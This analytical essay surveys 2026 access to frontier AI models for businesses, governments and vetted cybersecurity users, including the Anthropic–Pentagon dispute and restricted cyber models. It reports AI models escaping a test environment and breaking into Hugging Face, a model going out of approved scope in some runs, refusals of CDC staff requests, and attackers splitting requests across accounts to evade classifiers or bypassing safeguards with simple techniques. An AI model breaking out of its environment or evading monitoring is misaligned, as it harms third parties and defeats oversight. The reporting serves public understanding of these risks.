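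OpenAI tested Astra on difficult business situations, such as those where a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and 75% less often than Claude Fable 5.1. Confirmations and automated review reduced them further. These results come from OpenAI's own test and are relative. If Sol went wrong in 10 of 100 cases, Astra would go wrong in about one, a rate that a bank with a million requests a month might still find too high. However, OpenAI chose especially hard cases, so routine work should go better.

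### The dispute over stored prompts

When a bank's software sends a loan question to an AI model, details of the customer's debts go to another company's computers. Many regulated firms had relied on zero data retention, under which the provider's systems check prompts and answers and then discard them. Anthropic ended this for its strongest models on 9 June, when it introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. The change also covered those sent through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though Anthropic said it would not train on them. Anthropic already kept what people typed into its consumer apps, so the change affected only organisations with zero retention.

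Anthropic's reason was that a careful attacker splits the work into separate requests. The attacker might ask how a type of server handles passwords, then how to scan a network, then how to hide a program's activity, each from a different account and on a different day. A classifier that checks one request at a time may not flag any of them. Comparing them requires records that go back days or weeks.

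Metz quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many regulated customers found the policy hard to accept. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a drug company's safety reports, or a bank's market-moving information. A reviewer at Anthropic who opened a flagged conversation might have no right to read it.

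Anthropic's answer, which it announced in September and began rolling out in an early version on 23 November, is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company designed it with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group to which the largest US banks belong. It keeps the 30-day record but changes who holds it:

1. The bank stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys.
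2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, scans the stored data from time to time, for 15 minutes at a stretch.
3. The scans look for signs of serious misuse across sessions and accounts, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
4. If the software finds something, the bank gets an alert with details of the conversations and decides what to do.
5. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't read the data.

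The loan customer's question now stays with the bank or the software firm it has hired. FIS, which provides financial institutions with systems that move money, told Anthropic that it would keep the records in its own account and send alerts to its own security team.

The design addresses the privacy objection but gives up some safety. Anthropic can no longer read a flagged conversation to judge how serious it is. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, customers have to find staff to handle the alerts, and some will handle them badly. An attacker with keys stolen from five companies could also spread the work across all of them. Each company would hold a fifth of the evidence, and Anthropic could use only the alerts to connect the pieces.

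OpenAI never imposed the same rule. It offers zero retention on Astra's API to eligible customers it approves, although it rates Astra as its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It is also running early tests of private inference, which keeps OpenAI from seeing prompts or answers even while its computers process them. That would protect the loan customer better than either company's current offer, but OpenAI would rely even more on automatic checks.

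Which company is right depends on how many serious attacks become visible only over several weeks. If most do, OpenAI can miss attacks by someone who steals an approved customer's credentials. If blocking single requests and vetting customers stops nearly all serious attacks, Anthropic gave its customers a lot of trouble for little benefit. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it could accept some extra risk. From September, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready, so it kept no 30-day record for the customers who had objected.

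Subscribers without an enterprise account got no such choice, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June rule would still apply to them. For example, a customer who asks Fable about her loan through her own subscription can't keep her records from Anthropic, though a large bank can.

### How secure the demand is

Anthropic has grown mostly by selling more to companies that were already customers. In the year to September 2026, its revenue was about 13 times the previous year's, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If both figures cover all customers, those existing customers supplied about 70% of the latest year's revenue.

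Anthropic still has plenty of room to expand sales to large companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies) spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, compared with somewhat over 30% of the Global 2000 (the world's largest public companies). Some of the rest may buy from OpenAI or Google instead.

Many of Anthropic's large customers had signed no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, so they could leave at any time. Even those that stay may pay less for the same work. Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer has to run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Lowering the cost has worked so far because it led companies to order many more tasks.

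Growth slowed in the third quarter, though. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this to OpenAI's strong GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's weaker recent models and the data-retention rule on Fable. The rule may have mattered, since companies that need zero retention had a reason to choose OpenAI, but the public figures don't separate its effect from those of the other two causes.

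Anthropic's obligations are much harder to escape than its customers'. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly all of this is for computing, and much of it is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The company can therefore hardly afford to withhold its best model from paying customers for long, and it has strong reason to give way when the largest of them object to its terms.

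### Do businesses get the strongest models first?

The releases of 2026 give only weak support for the idea that developers will sell each new model to businesses before consumers because businesses pay more and are easier to identify. Businesses and consumers got Fable 5 on the same day, and OpenAI promised Astra to consumers within days of giving it to the first organisations. Microsoft released Astra to its business customers in stages, starting with a limited-access programme and adding customers over the following days.

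Consumers sometimes got access more easily than businesses did. Astra was off in enterprise workspaces at launch, so employees had to wait for an administrator to turn it on, while ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it without asking anyone. During the summer, a bank that required zero data retention couldn't use Fable on its usual terms, but its clerks could pay for the model at home whenever Anthropic had it on sale.

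Mythos Preview is the best evidence that the most capable systems will reach businesses first, since large companies were among its few users in April. But Anthropic chose those companies for their work on critical software, and any other company would have had to wait, even if it had offered to pay full price.

Businesses have a clearer advantage in how much they can use. A company can buy as many tokens as it can pay for and the provider can supply, while a subscriber runs into the plan's limits or has to buy credits. At work, many people will therefore see more of what these models can do than they see at home, if their employer enables the model. This doesn't help the loan customer, because the bank decides how capable a model to use for her question.

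## Use through governments, schools and hospitals

People also encounter frontier models through public bodies that employ, teach or serve them. These bodies can use a model on people's behalf, as the bank did with the loan customer's question, or give people accounts to ask their own questions.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in its work for the public, but the model refused some staff requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. At first, Anthropic's general safeguards determined what the CDC could do for the public with Claude, and later the company and the agency decided this together.

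California State University gives its students and staff direct access to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. OpenAI announced the arrangement in February 2025 and said it would cover more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The students decide what to ask, but the university picked the supplier, so students who would rather use Claude have to pay for it themselves. OpenAI decides which models the product includes and which requests they refuse.

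### What institutions have signed and what people use

The US defence department, which also calls itself the Department of War, has one of the largest programmes. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where its workforce can use AI models, with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. The site handles sensitive but unclassified material.

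About 3 million military and civilian workers have access to the Pentagon's AI tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). In July, GenAI.mil had recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, a senior official claimed that more than 2 million people, about two thirds of the workforce, had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That share is high, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told every member of the department to use the tools daily, and the count may treat someone who typed one question the same as someone who worked with a model all week.

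Other federal figures come from agreements and don't show how much the government uses the systems. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, though it could spend far less. In August Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov, its models for national security users, to all three branches of government.

Estonia has gone further than most countries in giving pupils access to AI. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that the country would provide ChatGPT Edu to its secondary schools, starting that September with about 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades.

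The price of such agreements gives a rough idea of what they can include. California State University agreed to pay about $17 million for 18 months, or roughly $1.80 a month for each student and member of staff. At Fable 5.2's list price, one person's monthly fee would cover less than a fifth of the $10 document task described earlier. As with other flat fees, the deal can be profitable if many students hardly use their accounts, and OpenAI may also hope that some become paying customers after they graduate.

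In health care, staff often use the model and patients see only the effects. The British government reported in October 2025 that more than 30,000 National Health Service workers had tried Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that runs largely on OpenAI's models, and saved an average of 43 minutes a day. The staff estimated the savings themselves, and the figure doesn't show whether patients were seen sooner or treated better.

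### What a public buyer has to settle first

When a ministry buys an AI system, it has to follow purchasing rules, and those rules can change the product. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes how an agency might start by giving bidders extra credit for joining a voluntary safety scheme and later refuse to consider those that haven't joined. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the US programme for checking the security of cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and was then written into law. Purchasing conditions can also apply to companies that never deal with the government directly. The energy department's clause on "unbiased AI", for instance, binds subcontractors at every level.

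Security checks narrow the choice of supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the defence department cleared its facilities for top-secret work. Secure hosting also weakens the developer's control over a model after the sale. Anthropic can't see directly how the department uses Claude Gov. The model's monitoring software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers is only a contractual promise. In a secure government system, Anthropic lacks the oversight that Shevlane expected a developer to have over a hosted model.

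Hospitals and schools handle records that the law protects. A US hospital needs a contract with any company that processes patient records for it, and the contract must limit what the company does with them. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable was therefore as awkward for a hospital as for a bank, and a small hospital has fewer lawyers and engineers to work out an alternative.

Governments outside the United States also have to consider who could cut off their access to a model. The US export controls in June kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. A foreign health service that had built its appointment system on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement at once, even though neither it nor Anthropic had chosen to end their contract. A government can guard against this by adding a second supplier or running a model on its own machines, but both options cost money and the substitute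 may be weaker.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

In the autumn of 2025, the US defence department was discussing putting Anthropic's model Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

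Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

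The department's argument, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports it, runs like this:

1. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, through training and safeguards.
2. Anthropic objects to some lawful military uses, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.
3. Claude might therefore refuse to work when soldiers depend on it.
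4. The department should keep such a product out of its systems.

Anthropic replied that the episode in the second premise was a misunderstanding and that it has no "back door" or kill switch for a model already in use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on the refusals at the CDC as evidence that the department's fear was reasonable, while the California court noted that the CDC had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

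The lack of a kill switch only partly addresses the department's concern, because an army needs new versions of the model and Anthropic trains each of them. But every developer trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing to sign. Both courts accepted that the department could buy from someone else, and the dispute was over whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk.

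The courts gave different answers, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to "any person", and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the act without any bad motive. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the rejected contract term, not because of Anthropic's views. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding, even though the laws differ. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the act requires deliberate subversion, and warned that the next supplier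 would have to give in or face the same designation.

| Measure against Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain under the 2018 act | Upheld; Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| Separate risk designation under defence procurement law | Struck down in California |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked in California |
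| Order to all federal agencies to stop using its products | Blocked in California |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they must remove Claude from their defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

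Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Even the full $200 million over two years would be little more than 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The wider ban was a bigger threat because contractors and other defence-related customers might have left too. Anthropic told the California court that this could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A developer that depended on government work would have found it much harder to refuse the department. The department could refuse Anthropic's conditions because it had other suppliers, and by September its staff had three other companies' models on GenAI.mil.

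### Would public institutions spread access more evenly?

Public provision could spread the benefits of AI more evenly than subscriptions do, if people use what they are given. When access to the strongest models is sold, the people who can pay get the most use of them. A public institution can give everyone on its rolls the same account, whatever their income.

GenAI.mil partly supports the argument. About two thirds of the defence workforce used it in one week, while only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for ChatGPT. The comparison favours the defence department because it gives staff free access and instructs them to log in, but institutions can do both.

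Workplace research also suggests that encouragement matters. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are useful. Where employers encouraged their use, 83% of workers had tried them, compared with 47% elsewhere, and use differed less between groups of workers. However, Otis and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, found that women used the technology less than men even when both had the same opportunity to try it. A school that hands out accounts without lessons may therefore mostly help the pupils who would have found a chatbot anyway.

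The second premise is weaker than it looks, because access can be equal within an institution and still differ widely between institutions. A student at California State University has an account that a young person who left school at 16 doesn't get. Equal accounts may also be limited. At $1.80 a month, everyone may get the same modest allowance, while a classmate with a $100 subscription uses the flagship model. Public provision can probably raise the minimum level of access, but it does much less to close the gap with people who buy more.

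### Defensive tools for small hospitals and local bodies

Differences between institutions matter a great deal in computer security, since criminals can use AI to attack a rural hospital that has no security staff. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes a provision for such places. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. "Where appropriate", these include covered frontier models, the ones whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by a classified test. (The order also provides for a voluntary government review of such models before their release.)

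Tillipman reads this as the start of a federal distribution channel for the strongest models. Such a channel would be unusual because it would favour institutions that need protection over customers who can pay. But the order gives hospitals no enforceable rights and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that it was unclear how the government would fund the tools for states and local authorities.

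Access alone might not help much either. A model that finds 50 weaknesses in a hospital's network is useful only if someone can check them and install the patches without shutting down the patient records system. A hospital without such a person may benefit more from the clearinghouse that the order calls for, which would be run with industry volunteers to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Like the Firefox user, the hospital would then get the patches without running the model.

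## Access for vetted users only

Under restricted access, a developer or a government approves users one by one or by category, and payment can't replace that approval. Any company in a served country can buy GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access.

Vetted access differs from a beta test, in which a company invites a few customers to find faults in a product it plans to sell to everyone. Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find faults in their own software, and it had no plan to put the model on general sale.

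Vetted access is harder to distinguish from ordinary sale when the approved group is large. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives people who do security work models that refuse fewer of their requests. It began in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April OpenAI was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, protect their account with a physical security key and prove their identity. Many adults could meet these requirements, so the programme looks rather like an ordinary sale with an identity check.

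OpenAI checks each applicant's identity, but it also considers what she wants to do and how much she could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it can turn down someone who passes that check. Access is therefore restricted, however many people get in. If OpenAI approved everyone who proved their identity, access would be much closer to general availability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

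News of Anthropic's model got out before the company was ready. A draft blog post leaked through human error and a badly configured website, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounted. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could cope. (A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way of using it.)

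On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to secure important software. It claimed that the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected other developers to have such models before long, perhaps including some who wouldn't be careful with them, and it wanted defenders to start first. It admitted that it didn't yet have safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a weaker Opus model.

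One of its examples was a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it had combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three projects had already issued patches.

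Besides Apple and JPMorganChase, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised them and the 40 or more other organisations in the programme up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out.

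By 2 June, the first partners, about 50 in total, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

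Mythos 5 replaced the Preview in June. In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches, on Mythos 5 for Claude Enterprise customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. This let more companies use the model to check their code, with a person approving every change, but didn't give them access to it for other tasks.

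On 6 October Anthropic moved from a list of partners to an application process. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, which had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, now has three levels, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members are moving to the level called Specialized Access. Applicants need a paid plan, and the basic Pro plan qualifies. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In April Anthropic had picked organisations by how many people depended on their software, but now a security professional can apply without being invited.

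### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI had taken applications from individuals early on and later added stricter levels above them. In June it expanded the programme under the name Daybreak and released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists, as OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced. In August it split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. By late 2026 the levels looked like this:

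| Level | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra too, and the specialist model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with a further approval | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

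Red customers can get far more help than Blue members. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described a test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers could use, completed 95.0%. Blue members can get help with reviewing code or studying malicious software, but very little with simulating an attack, which defenders also need to do.

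These figures measure refusals more than skill. GPT-5.6 Cyber was better than Sol at some specialised tasks, but Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up. The model OpenAI restricted in August therefore differed mainly in refusing less, and only partly in being able to do more.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, one level above its predecessor. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers, and NDTV reported that the other approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks.

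OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. They also found 948 flaws in Linux that a person with an ordinary account could use to take over the machine. In a mock power plant run by the security company Dragos, the model found two unknown flaws in software that manages the relays protecting electrical equipment. Most of these numbers come from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautioned that independent verification was limited. The Firefox result is the best supported because Mozilla judged the severity.

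### The head-start argument

Anthropic and OpenAI give much the same justification for restricting these models:

1. The new model can do harm that models already available can't.
2. Defenders who get it first can use it to repair important systems.
3. Access stays confined to those defenders.
4. They finish the repairs before other people have a model as good.
5. Restricting the model therefore prevents attacks that general availability would have allowed.

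The argument requires secrecy only until the repairs are finished. It also allows for selling a version with the dangerous skills blocked. But it depends on all four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What weaker models can already do

The best early evidence that Mythos Preview was more dangerous than its predecessors was a comparison of how well it and Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit software flaws they already had to start from. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's figures for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts.

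Public models, however, have been useful for finding flaws. Willison also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, who had noticed about a month earlier that AI-written security reports had gone from worthless to good. Few people outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview then, so most of those reports probably came from models that anyone could use. CyberScoop reported in June that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on the generally available Opus 4.8.

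OpenAI ran a more direct comparison on Linux. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, with the same testing system, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model, exploited 948. That nearly sixfold difference matters a lot to a maintainer who wants to fix every flaw, though the counts don't show whether GPT-6 Cyber also found everything that Sol did. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a model like Sol would be enough if he could get past its safeguards.

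The restriction therefore matters most for software that defenders have already searched thoroughly. Several generations of AI models had searched Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 flaws, and a criminal with a weaker model would probably have found few of them. Restricting the strongest model offers much less protection for an old program that nobody has checked.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

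Defenders can use these models to find software flaws, but fixing the flaws is slower, and not only at small hospitals without security staff. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

Unusually detailed figures are available for OpenAI's Linux project, in which agents examined a mid-October version of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the figures below come from *GPT-6 Cyber*, by the German technology site Hardwareluxx, and the number of critical findings comes from NDTV.

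| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct exploitable flaws, after merging duplicates | 948 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches | 304 |
| Fixes in the main kernel after ten days | 61 |
| Further patches waiting to go in | 43 |

The 104 patches covered at most about a third of the 304 critical findings. Ten days is not long for a project as large as Linux, and the later figure may be much better. But maintainers' time becomes the scarce resource when finding flaws is this cheap. The search cost about $1.21 million in model use, or less than $1,300 for each exploitable flaw.

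Press accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed a report that the owners of all the affected software had patched the flaws, while Hardwareluxx reported just over 60 Firefox fixes. Hardwareluxx's account is more believable because it gives separate numbers for each stage.

There are some signs that maintainers are catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quoted Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing on 8 November that fixes seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true". But the article also cited Google figures showing that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. Google's figures cover all kinds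 of software, much of which has far fewer maintainers than Linux.

Publishing a repair also creates a danger for everyone who hasn't installed it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of GLM-5.3-Flash, a small Chinese model. Researchers gave the model public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and it built a working exploit from the two. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and would have cost $20.40. When Google's engineers use their head start to repair a flaw, an office that updates its browsers once a month is at risk until it installs the patch, and Glasswing's partners can't make it do so.

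### Whether access stays confined

Each new user adds an account that someone could steal. Glasswing had about 50 organisations in April and 200 in June, and OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. Anthropic had already found that some misuse of its models involved stolen credentials. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it said it was seeing more attempts at misuse by criminals and by groups that wanted to copy its models' abilities.

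OpenAI has tightened its controls in response. Individuals must use a physical key that a thief can't copy over the internet, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from networks that OpenAI has approved. Approved companies may not put Daybreak inside products for their own customers unless they join a separate partner programme. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do less to stop a dishonest employee of an approved company. OpenAI would have to catch that person by monitoring their requests.

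Vetting also assumes that people are the ones who misuse the model. During the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's AI models. OpenAI itself was running them, so stricter checks on customers wouldn't have helped. (OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Cyber played no part in the attack.)

The company trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. In a test that put a tempting target outside the approved scope, the model left it alone in 99.93% of runs without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At those rates, the new model would go out of bounds seven times in 10,000 runs, down from 551. Customers will run a model like this far more often than that, and OpenAI still recommends isolating it from important systems.

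### How long the lead lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first came sooner, in August, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 with weights that anyone can download. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic that attackers now had the kind of model that Glasswing had been preparing defenders for. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

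Defenders therefore had four to five months, but they hadn't finished. The kernel that OpenAI examined in October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, still contained 948 exploitable flaws. Only 588 were previously unknown, so the other 360 had apparently been found earlier and not fixed.

A defender of the restriction could reply that what matters is whether flaws remain that GLM-5.3 could exploit, and that some of the 948 may be too hard for it. That's a good point, but GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same testing system. If OpenAI gave both models the same version of the kernel, a model well below the best could still exploit many flaws in it.

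So the head-start argument fails if it requires defenders to finish all the repairs. A weaker version is more plausible, because every serious flaw that defenders fix before attackers can find it leaves one fewer to exploit, and Glasswing's partners could start with the worst. By that reasoning, restricting a model for a few months is worthwhile when its users have enough staff to make repairs in that time. But each new model gives defenders both a new head start and a new set of flaws to repair. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, which would require the number of new repairs to fall from one model to the next.

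### Scarce chips and publicity

Very large models take a lot of computing capacity, and some people suspect that a company without enough chips to serve everyone might cite danger as its reason for limiting access. Anthropic did run short of capacity in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI gave capacity as one reason for limiting access to Astra at first.

A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, though it may well have helped to delay general availability in the spring. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work and promised them $100 million in credits, enough for the model to read 4 trillion tokens at the list price. If chips had been the only concern, it could have sold the model to the highest bidders for any use. The evidence has been stronger since June. Anthropic now sells Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos,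 to anyone at the same price, so a shortage of chips can't explain why only vetted users get the version with fewer blocks.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model, on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company might limit access at launch because it is worried about misuse or because it is short of chips, and the launch alone doesn't show which. If Google opens the full model to everyone as soon as it has enough chips, capacity was probably the reason. If it still reserves certain abilities for approved users after that, safety is the better explanation.

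Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought Anthropic's caution was warranted. The leaked draft suggests that Anthropic held its view before the announcement, but a draft blog post is also publicity. Outside confirmation is stronger evidence. Google fixed a serious Chrome flaw that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found, and Mozilla confirmed the 81 flaws found in Firefox.

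Those confirmations show that the models find real flaws, but the models could do so even if the restriction were partly for publicity. A better test would be for someone independent to give a restricted model and a public one the same software and budget, then count the exploits each produced. If the counts were close, the developer would gain little from the restriction besides publicity. A developer would also be more credible if it kept a model restricted while losing customers to a rival than if it did so only when nobody else sold anything similar.

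### The complaint from those left out

When an AI company chooses which defenders get access, it also affects which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on an AI company's permission. Another objection is that vetting is unfair to honest researchers. They wait for approval or get refused in the middle of their work, while attackers can download an open model and remove its safeguards without applying to anyone.

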